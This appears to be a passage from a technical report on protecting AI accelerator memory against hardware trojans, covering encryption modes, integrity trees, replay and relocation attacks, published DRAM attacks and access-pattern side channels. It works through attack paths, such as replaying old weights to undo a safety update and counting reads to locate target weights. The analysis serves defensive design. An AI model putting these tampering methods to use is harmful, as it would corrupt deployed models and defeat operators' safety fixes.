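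In counter mode, unprotected version numbers also put secrecy at risk. Suppose a block's version number is 8, and the trojan changes the stored copy to 7 just before the next write. The accelerator increments it to 8 and encrypts the new data with the same keystream as the old. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream and leaves P_old ⊕ P_new, so an attacker who knows the old weights can recover the new ones.

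The table assumes that the accelerator has overwritten the block under the same key since the trojan saved it, and that the XTS tweaks are secret.

| Protection | Result of a replay | Result of a relocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XTS, no tags | Old weights, intact | Random values |
| Counter mode, no tags, version number in DRAM | Old weights, intact | Random values |
| Counter mode, no tags, version number on the die | Random values | Random values |
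| XTS, tag over data and address | Old weights, accepted | Rejected |
| Either mode, tag also covers a version number in DRAM | Old weights, accepted | Rejected |
| Either mode, tag also covers a version number the trojan can't change | Rejected | Rejected |

### Integrity trees

An integrity tree lets a processor keep its version numbers in untrusted memory and still detect old ones. *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* describes the tree in the original SGX, which keeps the root on the die and everything else in ordinary memory.

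In the version that Hua and colleagues use as their baseline, one 64-byte line holds eight version numbers of 56 bits and a 56-bit tag. That tag depends on a further version number, which belongs to the line as a whole and sits in another line one level up. Each level has an eighth as many lines as the one below it. To read a block, the processor works upwards:

1. It fetches the block, the block's tag, and the line that holds the block's version number.
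2. It fetches the line one level up, takes the number that belongs to the first line, and uses it to check the first line's tag.
3. It repeats this for each level until it reaches a number stored on the die.
4. It now trusts the block's version number, and uses it to check the block's own tag.

When the processor writes a block, it raises the block's version number and every number above it, including the one on the die. If a trojan later returns the old block with its old version number, the check fails one level up. The trojan can also return old data for the higher levels in memory, but it can't restore the old number on the die, so the check fails there.

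For the 8-gigabyte model in the running example, the tree would have nine levels and take up 1.14 gigabytes, a seventh the size of the weights. If the die held 3,815 of the upper numbers, about 27 kilobytes, only five levels would remain in DRAM. The extra traffic is usually a larger overhead than the storage. Hua and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose protection at 20% to 30% for neural-network accelerators, and higher where memory bandwidth is scarce.

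Intel found the tree's overhead too high for servers and removed it from the server version of SGX. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of databases that run on secure processors, SGX protects at most 128 megabytes with the tree, while the server version protects up to 512 gigabytes without it. Johnson and colleagues explain that there were two ways to extend the tree. Adding on-die storage would have increased the protected memory only in proportion to the storage added, and each additional level would have multiplied the protected memory by eight but made every uncached read longer. A table in their paper, which Intel first published in 2021, shows that the server version lost both hardware integrity protection and protection against hardware replay.

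Intel did keep replay protection on the link between two processors in the same server. Ensuring freshness takes much less overhead there, because both chips are trusted and each can count messages. A suspect DRAM chip can't be trusted to keep a count, so the compute die has to do it alone.

### Version numbers from the accelerator's own schedule

An accelerator can often avoid the tree because it moves data in large pieces and in a predictable order. In MgX, Hua and colleagues' design, the accelerator works out each version number from information on the die, so it doesn't have to store or protect the numbers in DRAM. Every write to an address must get a new number, and every read must use the number from the latest write. Many addresses can share one number, since the encryption and the tag also depend on the address.

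For inference, two registers are enough. CTR_W counts the models the accelerator has loaded, and CTR_I counts the inputs it has processed:

version of the weights = CTR_W

version of a layer's output = CTR_I ‖ layer number

Suppose the accelerator is working on input 1000. It writes the output of layer 3 with the version number 1000 ‖ 3, and computes that number again when layer 4 needs the output. If the trojan returns the output of layer 3 for input 999, the tag doesn't match, because the accelerator made it with 999 ‖ 3. With 8 bits for the layer number and 56 for the input number, the accelerator wouldn't run out of version numbers for more than 2,000 years at a million inputs per second. It would then have to change its key, because a repeated version number would make old data valid again.

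The scheme also covers training, in which CTR_W counts weight updates. It can handle networks that skip some calculations depending on the input, because skipping a version number is harmless as long as the accelerator never uses one twice for the same address. In simulations of an open-source accelerator from Xilinx, MgX slowed inference and training by less than 1%.

In TNPU, the design by Lee and colleagues, a program in the protected part of the host processor keeps a table of version numbers, one for each array or piece of an array, and sends the right number with each of the accelerator's memory commands. The table is small enough to keep in a region of memory that does have an integrity tree. This design handles irregular schedules more easily than two registers can, but the operator must also trust the protected software.

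GuardNN also generates version numbers for writes on the die, but the untrusted host supplies the numbers for reading intermediate results. This doesn't threaten privacy, because a wrong number gives the wrong keystream and the data comes out random. Integrity is harder to protect, because the tag would verify if the host supplied an old number while a trojan returned the matching old block. GuardNN therefore signs a record of the commands it ran, which a remote user can compare with the commands that should have run. This exposes the replay after the inference but doesn't prevent it.

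### What replay gains against weights

The accelerator writes a model's weights once, when it loads the model, and only reads them while serving requests. If it picks a new key for each load, as MgX does when it starts a session, each address has exactly one valid block, and the trojan has no older one to return. Replay also doesn't help an attacker flip the 13 bits in the running example, because no earlier block contains those flips.

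That protection depends on the new key. If an accelerator kept its key through a restart but reset its counters, the second model it loaded would get the same version number as the first, and a trojan with enough storage could mix blocks from both.

Replay becomes useful to an attacker once weights change under the same key. Operators often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the main ones, and swap adapters as requests arrive. If one customer's adapter overwrites another's at the same addresses, a trojan can bring back the earlier one. MgX's single CTR_W is poorly suited to this case because raising it for a new adapter would invalidate the tags on all the unchanged weights, so the accelerator would have to rewrite the whole model. At the 6.4 terabytes a second assumed earlier, reading and rewriting 8 gigabytes takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which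 is acceptable for a weekly update but not for a swap on every request. A separate counter for the adapters would avoid this rewrite.

Repeatedly reshuffling the memory layout also gives the trojan more old ciphertext to return. Each reshuffle writes different weights to each address, so after 100 reshuffles under one key, an address may have held 100 different valid blocks. If the tags cover only data and address, the trojan can return any of them. Reshuffling to hide the weights can therefore help an attacker unless the version numbers change each time.

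Training rewrites the weights at every step. Without fresh version numbers, a trojan could freeze one layer at its earlier values by ignoring writes to it. The rest of the network would adapt, and the developers might not notice, since they sometimes freeze layers deliberately when fine-tuning a model. But freezing a layer gives the attacker little control over the result.

Intermediate results are a better target because the accelerator overwrites them on every inference. For example, if a security camera in a corridor sends frames to an image classifier, a trojan could save one layer's output while the corridor is empty and return it for every later frame. If all later layers depended only on that output, the classifier would keep reporting an empty corridor. The attack would leave the weights unchanged and require no knowledge of them.

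Language models also cache keys and values, the intermediate results for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word), so that they don't have to recompute them for each new token. Servers reuse this memory for one conversation after another. A trojan that replayed old entries could make the model continue as though part of another user's conversation were in its prompt. MgX's published rules cover image and recurrent networks but not this cache, whose entries were written at many different steps. One extension would give each conversation its own number and use it for all the conversation's entries. Storing 8-byte numbers for a thousand conversations would take 8 kilobytes on the die. The accelerator would need a new number whenever it overwrote an entry within a conversation.

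### A safety update undone

Suppose an operator finds that its 8-gigabyte model helps with dangerous requests, and the developers fix this by retraining one 32-megabyte matrix. The operator writes the new matrix over the old one without changing the key. The new matrix occupies 500,000 blocks of 64 bytes, each with its own tag.

The trojan ignores those writes. Weights normally receive no writes between loads, so the trojan can easily recognise a burst of them as its trigger. When the accelerator next reads address a, it gets the old ciphertext and the old tag. If the tag covers only data and address, the check passes for all 500,000 blocks, and the model behaves as it did before the update. The new file on the operator's disk is intact, so hashing it does not show that the accelerator is using the old weights.

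Now suppose the accelerator keeps the version number on the die and raised it from 7 to 8 for the update. The old block and tag are

C_7 = P_old ⊕ E_K(a ‖ 7)

M_7 = H_K(C_7, a ‖ 7)

The accelerator computes H_K(C_7, a ‖ 8), which has a 1 in 2^64 chance of matching M_7, so it almost certainly rejects the block. If the version number were stored in DRAM without a tree to protect it, the trojan would have kept the 7 there too, and the check would pass.

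This attack needs far less knowledge than choosing 13 bits. The trojan's designer doesn't have to know the weights or compute gradients, because the developers have already found the weights that matter and the write commands show where they are. But the attacker can only bring back behaviour that the model once had. A trojan that only drops the writes also can't hide from a repeat of the safety tests, because it hasn't kept the new weights to return during the test. To switch between old and new weights, it would have to store both versions of all 32 megabytes.

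A simple remedy is for the operator to load the complete updated model under a new key. The old blocks then fail their tag checks, or decrypt to random values if there are no tags.

A new key doesn't help if the operator's software loads an old file, because the accelerator encrypts and tags the old weights as though they were current. AMD had this problem with the firmware of its security processor, which manages the memory encryption keys. *SEVurity* recounts that researchers found a bug that let them run altered firmware. AMD fixed the bug in later versions, but an attacker could still install an earlier one. With altered firmware, the researchers extracted the key that the processor uses to prove it is genuine. MgX lets a remote user check a hash of the loaded weights, which exposes an old model if the user knows which hash is current.

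### Attacks on processor memory

Researchers have replayed and moved ciphertext on real machines, but only in the memory of ordinary processors. The results are still relevant to accelerators because the encryption is similar.

*SEVurity*, from 2020, relocates ciphertext on AMD servers. AMD's encryption at the time had no tags. The company relied on an address-dependent tweak to make a moved block decrypt to nonsense. On the first processors the researchers studied, the formula for encrypting a block m at address p was

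C = E_K(m ⊕ T(p))

The tweak T(p) was the XOR of one fixed constant for each address bit that was 1. If an attacker copies C to address q, the processor decrypts it to

m ⊕ T(p) ⊕ T(q) = m ⊕ T(p ⊕ q)

Ciphertext moved from one address to another decrypts to the original data XORed with a mask that depends only on the two addresses. The researchers copied known data to many addresses and solved a set of linear equations for the constants that determine the mask. They could then predict what any moved block would decrypt to. A few megabytes of known data were enough for them to place and run their own code in a protected virtual machine. Newer processors also XOR the tweak, the address-dependent value, into the ciphertext, but an attacker who knows the constants can correct for that.

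Against a model, the same weakness would give an attacker partial control over the weights. The 8-gigabyte model has 500 million 16-byte blocks, or about 2^29. An attacker who knows the weights could expect to find a block that, when copied over the target, sets about three chosen 8-bit weights to the exact values wanted and the other thirteen to unpredictable ones. Standard XTS prevents this because it computes the tweak with a second secret key, so the attacker can't predict the mask. The researchers concluded that only proper integrity protection would stop their attacks.

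AMD's next version, SEV-SNP, restricted which software can write to protected memory but still had no tags. The presentation *When Memory Lies* describes how BadRAM gets around the restriction by changing the size that a small chip on the memory module reports to the processor at startup. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3015, December 2024* (2024) explains that if a module reports twice its real size, two addresses can reach the same memory cells. Only one of them belongs to the protected virtual machine, so the attacker can save ciphertext through the other and write it back later. The equipment costs about $10, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded with firmware that validates the memory configuration at startup.

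Battering RAM defeats address checks that run only at startup. Its interposer passes addresses through correctly while the machine starts and redirects them afterwards. Intel's server version of SGX was exposed because it relies partly on such a check. Johnson and colleagues had recognised that removing the integrity tree would let two addresses reach the same protected memory, and that hardware could not detect some of these cases while the machine was running, so trusted firmware tests the addresses once, at boot.

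The researchers report that Battering RAM can read and write any data that SGX protects. This is easier because SGX encrypts all protected programs with the same key, so ciphertext saved from one program still decrypts after another program takes over the address. An accelerator that serves several customers should therefore give each a separate key. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the researchers consider tampering with modules during manufacturing or shipping a realistic way to carry out the attack, which is close to the memory trojan's threat model.

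WireTap and TEE.fail only read encrypted memory. Both work because XTS always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. According to Intel, the WireTap team recorded ciphertext for data with few possible values and built a dictionary to translate it back to plaintext. TEE.fail extends this from DDR4 to DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 cited in earlier work. They extracted the key used to prove that an Intel processor is genuine, then ran unprotected GPU workloads while still passing NVIDIA's check for confidential computing.

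A dictionary is of little use against a block of sixteen weights, which has too many possible values. But deterministic encryption would still help the trojan in the safety-update example. If the operator rewrote the entire model under the same key, the trojan could compare the old and new ciphertext to find which 16-byte blocks the developers had changed. In counter mode with a new version number, the ciphertext of every block would change, even where the weights had not.

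| Attack | Memory | What it does with ciphertext | What the attacker needs | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEVurity | AMD servers | Relocates it | Control of the host software and some known data | Later versions restrict writes by the host |
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5, AMD servers | Replays or corrupts it | Access to the module's configuration chip, $10 of equipment | Firmware update |
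| Battering RAM | DDR4, Intel and AMD servers | Redirects addresses to replay or corrupt it | Brief physical access, about $50 | Out of scope |
| WireTap | DDR4, Intel servers | Reads it | Physical access | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, Intel and AMD servers | Reads it | Physical access, under $1,000 | Out of scope |

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks like these are outside the threat models of the affected products. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. The original SGX protected against hardware replay, as Intel's table shows, but Intel gave that up to protect more memory. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, is therefore not quite right that threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks".

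Intel also recommends the integrity mode of its newer memory encryption, TME-MK, as additional protection. *TME-Box* (2024) describes this mode as XTS with a tag for every 64-byte line. The tag is stored in the memory module's error-correction bits, which the cheap interposer can't replay along with the data. A trojan inside the module could replay both because it handles both, and without a trusted version number, the old tag would still match the old data.

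An attacker doesn't always need control of the operating system. Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *DisARMed*, attacked ARM processors from an ordinary program by using different addresses that reach the same memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a read can return stale data without any tampering in the memory. Malicious host software changes a setting so that the security processor reads directly from DRAM and misses newer values still in the processor's caches.

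### Redirected addresses

*Deep TROJ* also puts valid weights in the wrong place, but it does so by altering the page table, which translates the virtual addresses that software uses into physical addresses in DRAM. Each changed entry replaces one block of 128 weights with another from the same model.

The attacker has to pick replacement values from those already in the model. The search first ranks blocks by gradient to find those that most influence the planned misbehaviour. It then computes the ideal values for those blocks, finds the existing blocks closest to them, and adjusts the image patch that activates the backdoor to match. With five entries changed, a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy on ImageNet (75.85%, against 75.84% before) and put 99.92% of images with the patch in the attacker's class. On a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes, five changes did better than the 413 steps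 that the earlier TBT attack needed. The experiments assume that the attacker knows all the weights and can flip chosen bits in the page table.

An integrity tag may not catch this, even with a trusted version number. Say the software asks for the block at virtual address x1, which should translate to physical address p1. After the attack it translates to p2, where another block of weights has been all along. The accelerator reads p2 and computes

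H_K(C_2, p2 ‖ version)

This matches the stored tag, because the accelerator did write C_2 at p2. The decryption is correct as well. The version number makes no difference, since MgX gives all of a model's weights the same one.

The tag has to cover an address from before the translation. If it covers the virtual address, the accelerator checks C_2 against x1, but the tag contains x2, so the check fails. Virtual addresses are awkward when two programs share one copy of a model at different addresses, so the model, layer and block number work better. The formula from Shrivastava and Sarangi already includes the layer and the block's index. In Battering RAM, by contrast, the interposer changes the address after the request has left the processor, so a tag over the physical address would be enough to expose the misplaced block. An accelerator that scrambles addresses to hide its weights should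 include the unscrambled address in the tag.

The other option is to protect the page table itself. GPUs keep theirs in the same memory as the weights, so a trojan could reach it. Tags would stop the trojan from forging a new entry, but the table changes whenever software moves data, and each change leaves an old entry with a valid tag. If the version numbers for the page table weren't trustworthy, a trojan could replay such an entry and direct the accelerator to the weights' old location.

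## What a trojan learns from addresses, read order and timing

Encrypting data doesn't hide the requests for it. A memory chip needs an address to find the right block, and a command to read or write it. A trojan on the memory path can therefore observe the access pattern, which consists of the addresses, order, timing, volume and direction of the requests. A randomized layout hides which data is at each address but leaves the rest of the pattern visible.

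A trojan can use the access pattern to time its attack, for example to when the accelerator fetches a certain layer. In some accelerators, the pattern also leaks information about the weights' values. Neither is enough to let the trojan set a weight to a chosen value, because that still depends on the encryption mode and the integrity tags.

### Working out a network's structure from encrypted traffic

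Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) recovered the structure of convolutional neural networks from accelerators with encrypted memory. These networks analyse images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across them. The attacker feeds inputs to the accelerator and records the address and time of each off-chip memory access and whether it is a read or a write, but can't read the data or look inside the chip.

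The attack relies on the accelerator running the network one layer at a time. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) describe its steps in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks that use this kind of indirect leak:

1. The attacker finds the layer boundaries. Each layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back, so a read from a recently written address marks the start of a new layer.
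2. The attacker sorts the data into three kinds. The accelerator only ever reads weights, reads a layer's input at the start of the layer, and mostly writes its output.
3. The attacker measures each array, which is easy because each one occupies a continuous range of addresses.
4. The attacker solves equations for the layer's dimensions.
5. The attacker discards solutions that don't fit the layer's running time.

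For a layer with a square input W_in values wide and D_in channels deep, and D_out filters of F × F, the main equations are

number of weights = F² × D_in × D_out

W_out = (W_in − F + 2P) / S + 1

Here P is the padding around the input and S is the step by which the filter moves. Different layers can fit the same measurements. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the second layer has 256 filters of 5 × 5, followed by an operation that shrinks the output to 13 × 13. A layer with 64 filters of 10 × 10 and a 26 × 26 output would also have 614,400 weights and write 43,264 results. It would need only 7% fewer multiplications, so the running time hardly distinguishes the two layers.

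Hua and colleagues narrowed AlexNet to 24 possible structures. An attacker can train all of them and keep the most accurate. In the researchers' tests, the candidates' accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. For SqueezeNet, a later network built from repeated modules, they found nine candidates by assuming that all the modules are alike. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, also used the way an accelerator reuses data it has already fetched, and recovered the complete structure of AlexNet and three other networks.

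The timing of repeated accesses also reveals structure. An accelerator works through a layer in nested loops, so it returns to the same tiles at regular intervals. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) applies a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its repeating components, to the sequence of fetched tiles. For the first layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, the transform had three clear peaks, which gave the sizes of the three loops.

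The structure of an open-weight model is public, so an attacker gains nothing from working it out. Layer boundaries still show a trojan how far the accelerator has got through the model.

### When the traffic depends on the data

Access patterns can reveal weights if the accelerator skips zeros. Networks that use ReLU produce many zeros, and some accelerators save bandwidth by not writing them to memory. The number of writes then shows how many results were above zero.

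Suppose an attacker sets one input value to x and all the others to zero. A result that depends on this input through the weight w and the bias b is

max(0, w·x + b)

The attacker raises and lowers x until the accelerator just begins to write this result. At that point w·x + b = 0, so

w / b = −1 / x

If the write appears at x = 0.4, for example, the weight is −2.5 times the bias. Hua and colleagues obtained such ratios from the write requests alone. An attacker who also learned the biases could calculate the weights, and would then have the original values needed to substitute chosen weights in counter mode. The method requires chosen inputs and an accelerator that skips zeros. Instead of ReLU, many language models use smoother functions that rarely produce an exact zero. A trojan would also have to get its counts to someone who could do the calculation.

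Skipped zeros also reveal the size of the filters. HuffDuff, an attack that Shrivastava and Sarangi analyse, feeds the network images that are blank except for one pixel. In a one-dimensional version with a filter of five weights, a pixel in the middle affects five results, the second pixel from the edge affects four, and the pixel at the edge affects three. The attacker moves the pixel inwards from the edge and works out the filter size from the position at which the number of affected results stops rising.

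Access patterns can also reveal a user's input. Grover, Tople and colleagues showed this in *PRIVADO* (2018) by attacking neural networks inside Intel's SGX, which runs on an ordinary processor rather than an accelerator. The software computed ReLU with a branch that accessed memory only for some values. The researchers ran 10,000 inputs of their own, recorded which branches the program took, and trained a simple classifier on the results. The classifier then identified the class of a new encrypted image with 97% accuracy for handwritten digits and 71% for small colour photographs. The attacked networks, using the actual images, scored 99% and 79%.

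Closing this leak added little overhead because matrix multiplication, which makes up more than 90% of the work in many networks, accesses the same addresses whatever the input. Grover and colleagues replaced the branches in the remaining steps with instructions that always make the same accesses. The complete system ran 17.18% slower on average across 11 networks.

### A trojan activated by an image

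The memory-controller trojan designed by Zhao and colleagues uses the access pattern to find its trigger. Hu, Zhao and colleagues developed it further in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (2020). The attacker supplies the memory controller's design to the accelerator's manufacturer, and everything else in the system is trustworthy. The trojan stays inactive until someone shows the accelerator a special image. It then makes the network misclassify images for a set period. It doesn't alter any weights, and the attack doesn't require the weights' values.

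The input image makes up less than 1% of the data that the accelerator reads, so the trojan has to find it among the weights and intermediate results. It does this by detecting when the previous inference ends. The accelerator collects a layer's results on the chip and sends most of them to memory near the end of the layer, so a burst of writes marks a layer boundary. The trojan then compares the number of reads in each layer with the number of writes.

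This ratio of reads to writes falls sharply when one inference ends and the next begins. VGG-16 ends with a fully connected layer, which has a weight for every pair of input and output. That layer reads about 4.1 million values and writes 1,000, a ratio of about 4,100. The first layer reads about 152,000 values and writes 3.2 million, a ratio of 0.05. The ratio therefore falls by a factor of about 86,000 when a new image arrives, if the accelerator reads each value once. In simulations of three accelerator designs, Hu and colleagues found that a fall by a factor of more than 2,000 reliably marked the last layer, while the ratio mostly changed no more than twofold between other layers.

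The trigger image is a fractal, such as the Sierpinski carpet, a pattern of squares that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each 64-byte read contains an 8 × 8-pixel piece. The trojan converts each piece to black and white and counts the pieces that match a reference piece from the same image in at least 57 of the 64 pixels. Ordinary photographs seldom contain enough matching pieces to activate the trojan.

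The trigger usually still works after an image is altered because its pattern is self-similar. It worked almost every time after light cropping, rotation or blurring, and 89% of the time when the software cropped an image from 900 pixels wide to 256. With heavy cropping, rotation and blurring together, it worked 91% of the time. About 256 of 1.28 million ordinary photographs (0.02%) set off the trojan by mistake, and none did with a second reference pattern.

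The simpler of the two payloads replaces randomly chosen intermediate results with zeros as the accelerator writes them to memory. Zeroing 30% of the results in the convolutional layers reduced ResNet-34's accuracy by 95%. In the fully connected layers, the loss of accuracy was roughly proportional to the share of zeros, so an attacker could control the loss.

The other payload makes the network choose a particular wrong answer. The trojan stores an adversarial patch, a 16 × 16 pixel image optimised to push classifiers towards one class. When the accelerator reads an input image, the trojan blanks part of it and inserts the patch. The four networks the researchers had used to create the patches chose the attacker's class, out of 1,000 possible classes, more than 80% of the time. Four other networks did so more than 60% of the time. Without the blanking, the patch worked less than 2% of the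 time.

| Version of the trojan | Circuit area | Share of the memory controller | Share of the whole accelerator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroes intermediate results | 807 square micrometres | 0.09% | 0.00024% |
| Inserts a patch | 2,161 square micrometres | 0.24% | 0.00065% |

Hu and colleagues calculated these areas from a detailed circuit design, but simulated the effects of both payloads in ordinary machine-learning software. They also tested the trigger in simulation and didn't build a chip. The results are good evidence that such a circuit would be small and that its changes would be harmful, but not that the whole attack works on a physical accelerator.

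### The same trojan in encrypted memory

Neither paper tests the trojan against encryption. If the cipher engine were between the arithmetic units and the memory controller, the trojan would handle only ciphertext.

The trojan can still find the layer boundaries and the start of each inference, because it only needs to count reads and writes. Integrity tags add some traffic to both, so the ratio between them changes far too little to hide a fall of 86,000.

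The trojan can no longer recognise the trigger image, because the repeated pieces of the fractal have different addresses and therefore encrypt to unrelated ciphertext. Two random pieces agree in at least 57 of 64 pixels only about once in 26 billion comparisons.

An attacker could use a trigger that doesn't depend on pixels. For example, an accomplice could send requests at an agreed rhythm, which the trojan could detect from the gaps between inferences. Because XTS is deterministic, the trojan could also respond to an image submitted several times in a row. Counter mode with a new version number for each input prevents this. If the accelerator skips zeros, the volume of writes varies with the image, and a trojan might recognise a class of images by a method like Grover and colleagues'. No published trojan uses any of these triggers, but encryption doesn't prevent a trojan from activating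 when the attacker wants it to.

If the zeroing payload sets ciphertext to zero, the accelerator decrypts it to random-looking values in either mode. These values would probably do at least as much damage as zeros, particularly in floating-point formats. The attacker loses fine control over accuracy but can still disrupt the model if there are no tags.

Inserting the patch is much harder. In XTS mode, the trojan can't produce chosen pixels. In counter mode without tags, it can flip chosen bits of the image, but the attacker must know the existing pixels to turn them into the patch. Attackers know the pixels of their own images, and perhaps those of the fixed background in a security camera's view, but not those of images that other people submit. If the accelerator checks tags, it rejects the altered image in both modes.

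| Step | What the trojan needs | Encrypted, no tags | Encrypted, with tags and trusted version numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find layers and the start of an inference | Counts of reads and writes | Works | Works |
| Recognise the fractal | Pixel values | Fails | Fails |
| Disrupt intermediate results | Ability to overwrite data | Works, with random values instead of zeros | The accelerator detects the change and can stop |
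| Insert the patch | Control over pixel values | Fails in XTS mode; in counter mode, works only on images the attacker already has | The accelerator detects the change and can stop |

### Finding a weight by counting reads

Zhao and Hu's trojan finds the image by its place in the sequence of requests, so it doesn't need the image's address. The same method could find a weight in a randomized layout.

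Take the 8-gigabyte model again, which the accelerator reads in 125 million requests of 64 bytes. Suppose one of the 13 target weights comes 5 billion bytes into the model, in the order in which the accelerator uses the weights. The accelerator fetches it with read number

5,000,000,000 / 64 = 78,125,000

A secret permutation changes the address in that request but not its position in the read order. A trojan that counts requests from the start of an inference therefore reaches the target at the same count under any layout. The counter needs 27 bits, and another 9 bits identify the target bit within the 64-byte block. Each target therefore takes 36 bits of storage, the same as in an unscrambled memory.

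The trojan could also use one inference to learn the new addresses. It would count to each target, store the address that appears there, and use those 13 addresses until the next reshuffle. At 6.4 terabytes a second, one pass through the weights takes 1.25 milliseconds, so reshuffling the memory every ten minutes would hide the weights for only a tiny fraction of each interval.

No published trojan finds weights this way. The designer would still need a list of targets for a particular model and the order in which the software reads its weights. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and their requests may not arrive in exactly the same order each time, which could throw off the trojan's count. A language model also reads its cached keys and values, which grow with the conversation, so the trojan would have to exclude those reads. It could limit errors by restarting the count at each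 layer. The model stores new keys and values in every layer for each token, and if those writes go to memory immediately, the trojan could use them to detect the layer boundaries.

A randomized layout creates a further problem for a trojan in only one part of the memory. Accelerators spread their data over several memory channels, each with its own chips and wires. If a secret permutation distributes the blocks randomly over eight channels, a trojan on one of them receives about 9.8 million of the 78 million requests before the target, give or take about 2,900. The target itself has a 1 in 8 chance of being on that channel. A trojan that handles all the traffic avoids this uncertainty, as does one on a single channel of an ordinary layout, because a fixed rule assigns blocks to channels.

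### How far the read order can vary

The accelerator could defeat the count by reading the weights in a secret order that changes with every inference. Much of the arithmetic allows this, because each result in a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. The accelerator can add the products in any order if it has room on the die for the inputs and the unfinished sums. With floating-point numbers, the order slightly affects rounding, so the same prompt might sometimes get a different answer.

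The accelerator can't start a layer until it has the previous layer's output, so it can't shuffle reads across the whole model without fetching weights long before it needs them. Shuffling within a layer is limited for the same reason. In a typical language model, the three matrices that produce queries, keys and values all use the same input, so the accelerator can mix their reads freely. It then applies the matrix that combines the results, the next group of matrices, and the layer's last matrix in that order, because each step needs the output of the one before.

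If the 32 layers each had four such stages of equal size, each stage would contain about 977,000 reads. A trojan that had identified the right stage would have a 1 in 977,000 chance of hitting a given target with one guess, about the same as when an accelerator shuffles 8-kilobyte rows across the whole model. Those odds protect well against an attack that needs 13 exact flips. Reading in random order also slows the accelerator, as fine-grained layouts do, because it has to open many more memory rows.

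A shuffled order protects small arrays much less. Normalization weights take effect between the large matrices, at a fixed point in the calculation. An 8-kilobyte array takes only 128 reads, and an attack like CoarseHammer could alter any of them. Permuting the whole memory doesn't help, because the accelerator still fetches the whole array at about the same time. Keeping the small arrays on the die avoids this. Otherwise, the accelerator would have to fetch them early, mixed in with the weights of an earlier stage.

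If memory is encrypted in counter mode without tags, a trojan that finds the right reads can flip exactly the bits on its list, so the 13-bit attack works again despite the secret layout. GuardNN's prototype would be vulnerable to this attack if it relied on a secret layout but read the weights in a fixed order.

### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM is a general cryptographic method for hiding addresses. Zhao and colleagues say it would stop their trojan because it conceals which requests are reads and which are writes, but they consider it impractical for accelerators because it uses so much memory bandwidth. Grover and colleagues rejected it for the same reason.

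The version that Zhao and colleagues cite, Path ORAM, arranges memory as a binary tree. Each block is somewhere on the path from the root to a randomly chosen leaf, or in a small buffer on the die. To access a block, the processor does the following:

1. It looks up the block's leaf in a table.
2. It reads everything on the path from the root to that leaf.
3. It assigns the block to a new random leaf.
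4. It re-encrypts the path and writes it back, moving blocks as far down as their leaves allow.

Every access therefore looks like a read and a write of one random path. For 125 million blocks, a tree with 27 levels and four blocks at each node would require 108 block reads and 108 block writes to fetch one block. A pass through the weights would take 0.27 seconds instead of 1.25 milliseconds. If memory speed were the only limit, a model that generated 800 tokens a second for one user would slow to fewer than four. Keeping the top of the tree on the die would help somewhat, but the table that records each block's leaf would occupy 406 megabytes and need its own protection.

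Even with that overhead, oblivious RAM doesn't hide the number of accesses or their timing. If the accelerator uses the weights in a fixed order, access number 78,125,000 still fetches the target, which is among the 108 blocks on the path unless it is in the on-die buffer. In counter mode without tags, a trojan could flip the same bit in all 108 blocks. The unwanted flips would hit arbitrary weights or unused space, and a few hundred scattered flips seldom harm an 8-bit model much. The trojan would need to recognise the start of an inference without counting writes, but a pause between requests could be enough. Oblivious RAM would therefore stop the trojan that Zhao and colleagues designed, but not necessarily one that counts accesses.

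### Dummy traffic and fixed-size transfers

An approach with lower overhead adds meaningless requests to disguise the real ones. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) examines six countermeasures, most of which add dummy accesses, shuffle addresses or keep some data on the chip, and reports breaking all six. The attacks needed at most 60,000 runs of a network, which the paper estimates would take 8 to 10 hours on real hardware.

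Some dummy requests are easy to recognise. One scheme added 784 dummy writes to the 1,568 real ones in the first layer of a small version of VGG-16, but the next layer never read the dummy data. Another scheme, DNNCloak, reads its dummy data and writes it back unchanged, so the ciphertext at those addresses stays the same, whereas real results would change it. Counter-mode encryption with a new version number for each write would remove this clue.

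Where the dummy requests are harder to recognise, the attacker can average them away. If X is the real volume of traffic in a layer and N is the added noise, the attacker measures

Y = X + N

X stays the same from run to run, so averaging many measurements gives X plus the average noise. If the average noise is a constant built into the chip, an insider can leak it, and for a memory trojan that insider could be the trojan's designer.

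NeuroPlug compresses the data before encrypting it, which multiplies the real volume by an unknown factor C:

Y = C·X + N

If 3 megabytes remain after the attacker has removed the noise, the layer's uncompressed data could be from 4.5 to 120 megabytes, because networks in the study compressed by factors of 1.5 to 40. The accelerator also packs the compressed data into bins of 60 kilobytes, leaves a random amount of space empty, and spends the same time on every bin. For VGG-16, Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that an attacker would have about 10^70 structures to consider, compared with 10^26 if the accelerator added noise without compression.

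Compression also reduces traffic, which offsets some of the added noise. In simulations with small image classifiers, NeuroPlug ran 15% faster than DNNCloak, the closest earlier design. The extra circuits add about 1.58 square millimetres to the 5.5 of the accelerator they protect, an increase of 29%. Connections that skip over layers remain visible, because they make the accelerator read old data again.

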